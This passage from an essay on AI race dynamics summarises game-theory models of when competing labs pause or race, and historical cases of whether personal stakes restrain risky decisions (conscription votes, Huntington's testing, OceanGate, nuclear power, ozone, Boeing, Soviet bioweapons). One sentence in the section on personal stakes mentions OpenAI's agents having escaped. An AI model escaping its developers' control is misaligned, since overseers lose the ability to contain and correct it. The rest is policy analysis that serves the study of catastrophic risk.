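The limit may come very late. Suppose a firm's progress raises its own profits at 50% a year and lowers its rival's at 25%, while the risk of disaster starts at 5% a year and doubles annually. By the paper's formulas, both firms stop after 3.3 years, with a 48% chance of disaster by then. If they could commit to a joint stopping date, they would choose 2.3 years, which lowers that chance to 25%. Even perfectly informed firms go too far, because each ignores the profits it takes from the other.

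When news of a stop travels slowly, the firm that stops first falls behind until its rival finds out. If the news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With faster news, the firms stop only after a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot shrinks toward zero as news gets faster, because there is less to gain by holding out.

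When the danger is great enough, racing forever can be ruled out even if news of a rival's progress arrives slowly. In the paper's main example, a year of racing has a 63% chance of ending in disaster. At a 10% discount rate, racing forever is ruled out if the average delay is under 15 years. At a 20% rate, the limit is 7.5 years. But these limits assume each firm is certain that the other is rational.

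### A rival who might never stop

Fudenberg and Koh then drop that assumption and let each firm suspect that the other is reckless and will race whatever happens. With the same numbers and an average two-year delay in the news, three outcomes are possible:

- If each firm thinks the other is less than about 9% likely to be rational, both always race until disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop together or race forever, but neither will stop first.
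- Above 17%, rational firms will usually stop. If each gives the other even odds of being rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because the danger in the example is extreme. If a year of racing had a 45% chance of ending in disaster instead of 63%, each firm would have to be about 38% confident in the other before racing forever was ruled out.

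When trust is low, a small improvement in monitoring could make cooperation harder, even though a large one would help. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational. If news that a firm has stopped takes several years to reach its rival, waiting for proof is unattractive, so rational firms may take a chance and stop together. Once the average delay drops below about 2.3 years, waiting becomes more attractive, and firms no longer cooperate in this way. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months.

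A reputation for recklessness also affects other people's choices. Musk has said he wants to be alive to see superintelligence, and a rival who takes that literally has less reason to stop first. His later support for pacing should help if rivals believe it.

### Why a bigger catastrophe might not slow the race

These models suggest that fear can restrain selfish firms. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He considers two players already in a race, each deciding whether to deploy an artificial general intelligence before the other does.

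In the simplest version, the first to deploy takes the whole prize. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *p* the probability of catastrophe and *D* the harm a catastrophe does to each player. The payoffs are:

Deploying first: (1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *D* − *I*

Being second: −*p* × *D*

The catastrophe term, *p* × *D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever (1 − *p*) × *V* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

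Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the risk is 20% and a catastrophe costs each player 1,000. Deploying first has an expected payoff of −130, compared with −200 for being second, so a player deploys despite the expected loss. A player would deploy for any prize above 12.5, but the expected payoff is positive only if the prize exceeds 262.5. Tan calls the gap between these two values the "suicide region". Raising the cost of a catastrophe to 10,000 widens the gap, because the upper value rises to about 2,513 while the lower one stays the same.

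The result depends on what a player expects to happen if they hold back. Tan compares deploying with letting the rival deploy, which are worth −130 and −200 in the invented example above. The models in which fear restrains people also include the possibility that nobody deploys, which is worth 0 here. Someone who believes a pause could lead to that outcome should prefer to pause, and more strongly as *D* grows. Tan notes that the catastrophe term does not cancel in nuclear deterrence, where holding back means survival. He also notes that the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, which finds room for cooperation, covers choices made before the race begins.

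So both results can be right. If a rival is certain to deploy, making the catastrophe sound worse gives a selfish person no additional reason to wait. They need evidence that the rival would stop too.

The cancellation also requires that the risk be exactly the same whoever deploys. In Tan's model, safety improves with time, so holding back may lower the risk if the rival then deploys a little later. Even a tiny reduction is enough for the size of the catastrophe to matter again. Suppose holding back reduces the risk from 20% to 19%. If catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, deploying first is still better (−130 against −190), but if it means a loss of 10,000, waiting is better (−1,900 against −1,930).

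The prospect of catastrophe can also give a player a reason to hurry. If a player believes their own system has a 15% risk of catastrophe and the rival's has 20%, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, the difference in risk adds 50 to the value of deploying first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI may have the strongest reason to hurry if they trust only themselves to build it.

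Tan is also cautious about openness. Reliable monitoring lets a leader relax while its rival is far behind, but a laggard that learns the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system in self-defense. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found in their 2013 model that knowing a rival's capabilities can be dangerous.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that firms may race at an expected loss. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the expected value of reaching artificial general intelligence changes from positive to negative for each firm, but they still race. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so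 it may as well try to win.

In the same model, a firm has a selfish reason to slow down first. If it can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach, its rivals should slow down in response, and all the firms can end up better off.

### How much of the race is about winning

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much rivalry speeds up development. He models three labs during a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to research into stronger AI. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, but a lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize.

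Gan compares this race with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that is best for the labs as a group. That level does not account for harm to everyone else.

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab adopts the best common share alone | 35% at the other two | 20 months at the other two | 57% |
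| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The labs' shared self-interest would favor something close to a halt in capability research, but each lab acting alone has strong reasons to hurry. Gan measures the danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks over the whole takeoff. Under a common rule, the labs would accept another month of delay if it cut this total by just 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would demand a cut of 8.3 points. About 0.25 points of that come from impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to other labs, and 7.5 from the wish to win the prize.

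These numbers are illustrative. Gan takes the 75% risk and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The prize's large role therefore partly reflects that assumption. If the risk were 25% instead of 75%, a racing lab would accept another month's delay if it cut the risk by 1.7 percentage points, and the common rule would reduce the risk to about 4%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, reproduces the race he assumes.

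One lab slowing down alone achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule does. Going from two labs to four or five shortens the takeoff from about 28 months to less than 15 and raises the risk from 53% to 81%. Gan also finds that if every lab published its capability research immediately, all of them would slow to the common-rule pace, because nobody could get ahead. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it would help foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

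Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026. In this voluntary agreement, six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits, but not to any limit on speed. He concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before by speeding up. If the audits led every lab to raise its spending on safety from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited speed. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel a quarter to a third of the benefit.

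Labs in Gan's model choose one speed and keep it, so they can't promise to slow down if others do or threaten to race if others cheat. He predicts that a voluntary promise about speed would collapse, but this prediction therefore doesn't apply to the repeated game in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where the threat to race can keep firms at a safe pace. The accord might help in that game by making hidden progress visible to rivals, but Gan notes that it doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

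### If disaster costs a firm only its profits

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. They add that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered any harm to society. The same is true if the people in charge consider that they could die themselves.

In the opening example, a firm with a 20% discount rate would rather race alone (56) than keep to a joint pause (50). But if its owner would also die in the disaster, and values being alive at more than 6 a year on top of the profits, the owner should pause if the rival does. In the later example, pacing together beat racing together once the danger passed 5% a year. That cutoff falls to 2% for owners who value being alive at nine times their current profits.

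The labs in Gan's model respond similarly. If a lab's head values survival for its own sake, the prize makes up a smaller share of what they have at stake. If that share falls from half to a quarter, racing labs cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to about 8%, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%.

Investors with a small part of their wealth in one AI company may accept more risk than its head should, if they think of disaster as the company's collapse. Reminding the investors and the head that they could die makes a joint pause more attractive. But if a rival is certain to race, the reminder gives them a reason to hold back only if their own racing adds to the danger.

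## Evidence from people who were personally exposed to the danger

The models assume that people who could die in a disaster take that risk into account when they decide. The best test comes from the United States Congress, which voted on conscription many times between 1917 and 1974. Only some members had sons the army could draft.

### Legislators with draft-age sons

McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017), in *No Kin in the Game*, compared legislators who had at least one son of draft age with those whose only children of that age were daughters. They found 140 votes that were clearly for or against conscription, covering 2,287 legislators and four wars. They determined the ages and sexes of the legislators' children from census records, obituaries and other sources. The main comparison uses 103 of the votes and 1,427 of the legislators.

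The draft took only men, and a child's sex is a matter of chance. The two groups should therefore, on average, have had the same views about war and faced the same pressure from voters and parties. They differed in whether conscription put their own child at risk. Raising boys might also change someone's politics, so McGuirk and colleagues compared legislators with the same number of sons and the same number of children overall.

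Legislators with draft-age sons voted for conscription 56% of the time, and those with only draft-age daughters 63% of the time. After statistical adjustments, the gap is 7 to 11 percentage points. The two groups did not differ on votes unrelated to the draft. For comparison, legislators were about 11 points more likely to support conscription when their own party held the White House.

Legislators whose only son was just over the upper age limit for the draft were 18.8 percentage points more likely to support the draft than those whose only son was just under it. The age of an only daughter made no difference.

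McGuirk and colleagues also followed the same legislators over time. Legislators were about 12.5 percentage points more likely to vote for conscription one year after their youngest son passed the upper age limit than one year before. Much of their opposition disappeared once their own sons were safe. If fear for their sons had led them to learn how much war harms families in general, they should have gone on opposing the draft.

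The danger to each son was fairly small. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man who registered for the draft had a 0.2% chance of dying in battle, though he also risked injury and lost years of ordinary life. Evan Hubinger estimates a chance above 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade. If he is right, each person's risk of being killed by AI is more than 50 times a registrant's risk of dying in battle.

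Still, going by the raw averages, having a son at risk turned only about one in nine legislators' votes for conscription into votes against it. A shift of that size can change the outcome in a divided legislature. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that if every legislator had been exposed in this way, 30 of the 88 votes that went in favor of conscription would have had the opposite result.

A legislator's vote rarely decides the result alone, so these legislators acted on a personal stake without much assurance that it would help. Doing so may also have hurt some of their chances of reelection. During World War I, when the draft was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win reelection. But they did not face the problem an AI company faces, that a rival can take advantage of its restraint. The stake was also a son's life rather than the legislator's own, so the study is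 strictly evidence about concern for family.

### Why self-interest explains so little of public opinion

Self-interest seems to matter much less among ordinary voters. A 1990 research review by David Sears and Carolyn Funk found that economic self-interest had only a limited effect on the public's political attitudes, according to Wikisum's *Sears and Funk*, a set of student notes on the article. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2015), strongly agrees. He has his graduate students look for political views that self-interest predicts well, and most find almost none.

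Weeden and Kurzban (2017), in *Self‐Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, dispute this consensus. They find that people's circumstances predict their views on redistribution, discrimination and sexual freedom. In a passage reprinted in the National Speech & Debate Association's *BQ Sample Affirmative 1*, they also point out that political scientists usually count family as part of a person's self-interest. By that definition, a legislator who protects a son is acting out of self-interest.

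Much of the dispute is about which other factors to hold constant. Suppose rich people are 20 points more likely than poor people to oppose a tax, but only 5 points more likely when researchers compare people with the same ideology. Self-interest explains up to 20 points of the gap if wealth made the rich conservative, but at most 5 if they were conservative for other reasons. Caplan, in *Rejoinder to Weeden*, says he would change his mind if the effects of self-interest shrank by less than a quarter once researchers controlled for ideology and similar factors, and if those factors had little effect. The study of Congress mostly avoids this problem because legislators' ideology doesn't determine the sex of their children.

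The two sides are closer on when self-interest matters. Dennis Chong, Jack Citrin and Patricia Conley found that people with a clear stake in an issue tend to follow their self-interest, while those without one are more easily swayed by arguments about society as a whole, according to Wikisum's *Chong, Citrin, and Conley*. Kurzban concedes in Penn Arts & Sciences Magazine's *Democracy May Be Less Deliberative Than You Think* that self-interest may not matter on subjects "distant from everyday concerns". A smoker can see at once what a cigarette tax will cost, but it takes a long argument to show how a new AI model could lead to one's own death. A decision-maker who has not followed that argument may be more persuaded by the danger to their country than by the danger to themselves.

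### People who would rather not know

Huntington's disease is an incurable hereditary brain disorder that cuts healthy life expectancy to about 50. Someone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of developing it, and a cheap blood test can show for certain whether they carry the gene. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2011) studied Americans at risk, about 1,000 according to CNN (2016). Fewer than 10% took the test before they had symptoms.

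NBER's *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2012) notes that the untested people put their own risk far below the true figure. They also made decisions about children, savings, work and retirement as if they did not have the disease, while people who knew they had it behaved quite differently. If the untested had accepted a risk of around 50%, their plans should have fallen in between.

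Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which people partly choose what to believe. A hopeful belief makes the years of waiting more pleasant but leads to worse plans. In an invented example, a woman at 50% risk gets 10 units of satisfaction from years of expecting good health and none from years of expecting illness. If she takes the test, she averages 5. If she skips it and convinces herself that she is healthy, she gets the full 10 but has a 50% chance of losing 6 because she planned for the wrong life. Her average is then 7, so she is better off not knowing. If planning for the wrong life would reduce her satisfaction by 12 instead, her average without the test falls to 4, and she is better off taking it.

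This is similar to Bénabou's account of denial in groups, except that here one person can be in denial alone. Part of the optimism may instead be an early effect of the illness, which can reduce people's awareness of their own symptoms (the subject of *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*). Oster and colleagues also found that people at higher risk were more likely to take the test, which suggests that denial gets harder as the evidence gets stronger.

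A positive test for Huntington's can't save the person who takes it, but someone with power over AI might prevent the disaster they fear. That person therefore has much more to lose by being wrong about the danger, and more reason to find out whether it is real, unless they are sure that rivals will build superintelligence anyway.

### The OceanGate submersible

Stockton Rush, the head of OceanGate, had a more direct stake in safety than any of the legislators. He regularly piloted Titan, the company's experimental carbon-fiber submersible, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. On June 18, 2023, Titan imploded at a depth of more than 3,300 meters, killing Rush and the four other people aboard. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concluded that the disaster was preventable.

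Rush had received many warnings. In January 2018 his director of marine operations listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention, and argued for more hull testing. OceanGate fired him within a week. More than 20 submersible professionals then signed a letter urging Rush to follow the industry's safety practices. That December he took Titan to 3,939 meters alone, and the company announced that the dive had completely validated its engineering.

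In April 2019 an experienced submersible pilot joined Rush on a deep dive and heard noises like gunshots from one part of the hull. He told Rush that the noises suggested a defect, but Rush planned up to five more dives. The next month, another pilot found a crack about four feet long. According to a former director of engineering, Rush wanted to grind it out and dive again within three weeks. Rush retired the hull only after pressure tests confirmed that it could not go deep again.

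OceanGate built a second hull for its submersible. In July 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang as the vessel came up from the Titanic. The company's sensors showed that the hull behaved differently afterwards, but nobody analyzed the data properly. The National Transportation Safety Board found that OceanGate didn't know the vessel was damaged, as Fatimah (2025) reports in *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws*.

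The Coast Guard investigators blame financial pressure and overconfidence, among other causes. Rush advanced the company $1.85 million in the year before the disaster. He also kept telling people that Titan's acoustic sensors would warn them if the hull was about to fail. An engineer from the University of Washington testified that the system could help decide whether the hull was fit for its next dive, but was not designed to predict a sudden failure during a dive.

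Rush's willingness to get into Titan is good evidence that he thought it was safe, but not that it was safe. Fear of death gives people a reason to avoid dangers they recognize, but he had persuaded himself that he had this one under control. Surviving earlier dives may have made him more confident than he should have been. Even if every dive had a 10% chance of killing him, he would have had a 35% chance of surviving ten. Each dive also put more stress on the hull, so the early successes were weak evidence about the later risk. AI developers can make a similar mistake if they treat the safe release of several weaker systems as proof that they can control a much stronger one.

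Rush's director of engineering did stop him, at least for a while. In spring 2019 he refused to approve that year's trip to the Titanic, and the Coast Guard investigators credit him with blocking it. Rush fired him that summer. By the 2023 season the post was vacant, so there was no director of engineering to refuse. A selfish company head who knows he might be overconfident should want someone who is willing to refuse him, and should make that person hard to fire.

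We can't tell from one case how often a personal stake makes people more careful. Rush is famous because he died, while nobody investigates owners who get frightened and cancel a dive. The Coast Guard investigators say that commercial submersibles had a strong safety record under the established deep-sea rules, and self-preservation presumably motivated some of those owners and pilots. Rush might have taken even greater risks if he had stayed on the surface. People who volunteer to pilot experimental submersibles also probably tolerate more danger than most, though the same may be true of people who start AI companies.

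### When a personal stake changes a decision

| | Did they accept the danger? | Could they reduce it? | What did they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators with draft-age sons | Yes | A little, by voting | Opposed conscription more often |
| People at risk of Huntington's | Most played it down | No | Mostly avoided the test |
| Stockton Rush | No, he trusted his sensors | Yes, by not diving | Kept diving |

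All three dangers were deadly, so the size of the stake can't explain the difference. The stake in AI risk is easily large enough, since AI could kill decision-makers along with their children.

The danger from AI is much less certain than the danger from a military draft. Everyone in Congress knew that soldiers died in wars, and the law stated which ages the army could take. AI company heads disagree about whether the risk is "very low" or 20%, and there is no past extinction to settle the question. The Huntington's evidence suggests that people will use this kind of doubt to choose a comfortable answer. An alarming accident reduces the doubt, as Altman seems to have found when OpenAI's agents escaped.

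Whether AI risk is near enough to influence someone depends on that person's forecast. McGuirk and colleagues found the strongest effect when they counted sons up to four years below the minimum draft age as exposed, and a weaker one when they extended the cutoff to five years. Legislators seem to have looked ahead about as far as a war might last. That range includes a company head who expects superintelligence in three years but not a minister who expects it in 2050.

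The danger also has to be hard to escape. Legislators became more willing to support conscription once their own sons were too old to be drafted. A decision-maker who expects to survive an AI disaster on a remote estate may similarly become more willing to put everyone else at risk.

The comparison between legislators and company heads is weakest on whether the choice reduces the danger. A legislator who voted against conscription made their son slightly safer, and nobody could exploit the vote, but a company that pauses alone may only let a rival get ahead. A minister deciding whether to join a verified international limit is more like the legislator. Fear for one's own life or family should therefore be more effective at building support for limits that bind everyone than at making one company stop by itself.

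## Evidence from industries and states that faced shared disasters

Companies and governments make most of the important decisions about AI, but organizations can't fear for their lives as people can. Their leaders will hold back only if they expect a disaster to hit them or their organizations and think holding back would help. Five cases show how often this has happened. The questions for each are who the disaster would have hit, how visible it was, whether one actor's restraint did any good, what people did, and what outside pressure they needed.

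### Whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group planning the atomic bomb in Berkeley whether the bomb's heat could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each fusion released enough energy to start more, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone, including the physicists. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, crossed the country by train to discuss the risk with his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe checked the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", as he later told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

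Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a classified report in 1946, a year after the first test. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains it. The reaction can spread only if hot air gains more energy from fusion than it loses as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men assumed a very high rate. They also assumed that each fusion released the maximum possible energy.

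Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The report calls the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It shrinks as the air gets hotter, to about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees, but a bomb heats the air to only a few million. The report still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rate and found it lower than the report had assumed.

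The popular story that the scientists accepted a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

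Bethe said there had never been any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Compton's quotes in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. But Bethe had been more cautious soon after the war, when he told senators that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. Bethe (1946) also called the public's concern "very well taken".

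The scientists took a danger to themselves seriously enough to investigate it, which is encouraging. But the answer let them carry on, so we don't know whether they would have stopped. They also had a rival to worry about. Fear of a German bomb, which had led Albert Einstein to sign Leo Szilard's letter to Roosevelt, kept them working while they checked. (Germany had mostly given up by 1942, because its physicists doubted they could finish in time to affect the war.)

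If Buck reported Compton correctly, Compton would rather have accepted "the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending humanity, which is the reverse of "Better dead than Red". Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, more than 30,000 times the limit Buck attributed to Compton. AI developers also have no equation like the one that reassured Bethe.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

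In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the accident turned the public against nuclear power, and every American utility with a reactor suffered for one company's mistakes. Nine months later the industry founded its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews for his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), and found that safety practices before the accident had been appalling.

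A shared danger doesn't automatically make each company careful. Suppose an accident at any plant would cost each of 26 utilities $1 billion, and a $50 million precaution would lower one utility's chance of an accident by one percentage point. The precaution would save that utility only $10 million on average, so the utility wouldn't take it alone. But if all 26 took the precaution, each would spend $50 million and save about $260 million. A selfish utility should therefore want an inspector who makes everyone take it.

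*Changing Business as Usual*, from the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling and gives the best short account of how it worked. At the time, teams of about 20 people, many of them from other utilities, inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which triggered a shutdown. Once a year, its president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and read out all the grades. Anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

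Grades also affected costs. The utilities' mutual insurer charged lower premiums for sites with top grades, and any utility that left INPO would probably have lost its coverage. None ever left. (Whether insurance could restrain AI companies in the same way is a separate question.)

Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the share of time reactors were running rose from about 60% to over 90%, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so careful operation made the utilities money, which helps explain why they cooperated. But an AI company that takes more care may release its next model later and earn less.

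The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed the nuclear industry's peer pressure with legal power. From December 1984, inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little. The plant stopped only when the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987, more than two years after INPO began reporting problems. INPO then convened an industry panel, which condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

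Even the two together have missed safety problems. The watchdog group POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had not fully made. In 2001, NRC inspectors were so worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that they drafted an emergency shutdown order. Senior officials held off on issuing it, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. A few months later, workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel.

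The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much of the credit for nuclear safety to protesters, who learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. On this view, the utilities policed themselves because the protesters had made carelessness expensive. INPO still works closely with the NRC, whose *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, includes a section by INPO.

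### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Chemists proposed this in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production, and they later agreed to phase it out completely.

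The Montreal Protocol was a bargain for the United States. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives official estimates from the 1980s of its costs and benefits, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties carry out the protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The US carries it out alone | 1,363 | 21 | 1,342 |

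Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer, including more than five million American deaths by 2165. Even acting alone, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent. Restraint was in its interest whatever other countries did, so this was close to Grace's sand case. But acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage. By the same estimates, ozone loss in 2050 would have been about 10%, instead of 16% with no controls, but roughly half the ozone would have been gone by 2100 in both cases.

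Ronald Reagan, who backed the Montreal Protocol over the objections of some of his own officials, also stood to benefit personally. He had skin cancers removed from his nose in 1985 and 1987. The figures are enough to explain his decision, though people have wondered whether his health influenced him.

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, changed sides more slowly. In 1975 it promised to stop production if good evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. Around 1980, when regulation began to look unlikely, it cut back research on substitutes. In 1986 it endorsed international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. But in early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify stopping production. Later that month, after a large scientific review found ozone loss well beyond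 Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would phase CFCs out.

DuPont's executives and their families would have suffered from ozone loss like everyone else, but that had been true since 1974. By 1988 the science was stronger and a treaty was coming anyway. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the substitutes could sell for more. *There's Money in the Air* (1997), by James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, argues that the company saw a commercial advantage in regulation because a ban would force customers to buy the new chemicals, which DuPont was better placed than most rivals to supply.

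Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. By one estimate he uses, Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. The United States never ratified the treaty. The estimate is open to dispute because it depends on how economists value distant harm and unlikely catastrophes, but American leaders acted as if they believed something like it.

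The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), puts more weight on how the two treaties were designed. Montreal's members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing more trade as more countries joined. From 1990, a fund also paid poorer countries' extra costs, which helped bring in China and India. Kyoto had no comparable penalty for staying out. The two explanations are compatible, because the trade restrictions and the fund gave other countries reasons to follow the United States, which had its own self-interested reason to lead.

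An AI treaty could copy the trade limits, for example by denying advanced chips to countries that stay out. The substitutes would be harder to copy. Refrigerator buyers don't care which chemical is inside, but a safer product that does less won't satisfy someone who wants to be the first to build superintelligence.

### Airliners

In the 1950s only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year. Boeing and the airlines couldn't grow unless people stopped being afraid, so they had a strong reason to work with the Federal Aviation Administration on safety. By 1991 there were ten to twenty times as many flights, but only four or five accidents a year, according to *Changing Business as Usual*. Accidents per flight had fallen by more than 95%.

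A crash rarely kills the people who run an airline, so the danger to them is mostly financial. Economists have measured this danger using share prices. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman, in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), found that a fatal crash cost an airline's shareholders about 1% of their shares' value on average, much less than the total harm it did. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney, in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), found a clear loss only when the airline was to blame. Andrew Chalk found a similar pattern for manufacturers, whose shares fell when investors suspected that the aircraft was at fault.

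Investors punish carelessness, but only after they have worked out who was careless. That can take months, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018 a new MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Software that Boeing had barely mentioned to pilots had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Boeing's shares fell at first, but by March 1, 2019 they had reached a record of about $440, over 20% higher than before the crash. Nine days later a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and the shares lost about 10% in a week.

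Neither Boeing's investors nor the FAA got the 737 MAX grounded after its first crash, although the FAA's own analysis suggested that it might crash about 15 more times over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. After the second crash, Chinese regulators grounded it within a day and others quickly followed. Boeing's chief executive called Donald Trump to argue that it was safe, but the United States grounded it anyway, for 20 months. The affair cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so a selfish company with good foresight would have paid for a second sensor check at the start.

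The FAA had weakened its own oversight by letting Boeing employees approve much of the MAX's design on its behalf. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the oil spill commission had praised an earlier form of this arrangement as a good way to share scarce experts. It probably is, as long as the employees can refuse their managers. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that some of these employees had known about problems and had not told the FAA.

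### Soviet biological weapons

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling germs as weapons. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, which Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, some of which could have spread back to Soviet cities if anyone had used them.

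In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Matthew Meselson and colleagues investigated after the Soviet collapse and reported in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that at least 66 people had died, nearly all of whom had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet biological weapons program moved much of its anthrax production to a remote site in Kazakhstan and continued. In 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist in the program, died after accidentally injecting himself with Marburg virus. Ken Alibek, a senior official who later defected, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that Ustinov's colleagues took the virus from his body and developed it as a weapon.

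Several things weakened the fear that should have restrained the Soviet officials in charge of the biological weapons program. They gave their orders from Moscow, and the people who died were mostly workers in a provincial city. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so an accident with it stayed local. Many Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were cheating, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections that could have shown otherwise. And because the program was secret, voters, insurers and newspapers couldn't hold it accountable for an accident.

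Another defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, told British intelligence about the program in 1989. Britain and the United States then pressed Moscow to stop, and Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to it in 1992, though the US government has since said that Russia still has an offensive program.

In 1969 Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. His advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons, and feared that American research would show poorer states how to make a cheap substitute. This restraint came from self-interest and didn't depend on trusting the Soviet Union. But Nixon hardly wanted the weapons, and Congress and the public were already angry about chemical and biological testing.

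### What the successes had in common

| | Who would be hit | How visible the danger was | Did restraint by one actor help? | What people did | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | Everyone | Only in theory, but physicists could calculate it | Only if no rival built a bomb | Checked, then went ahead | None |
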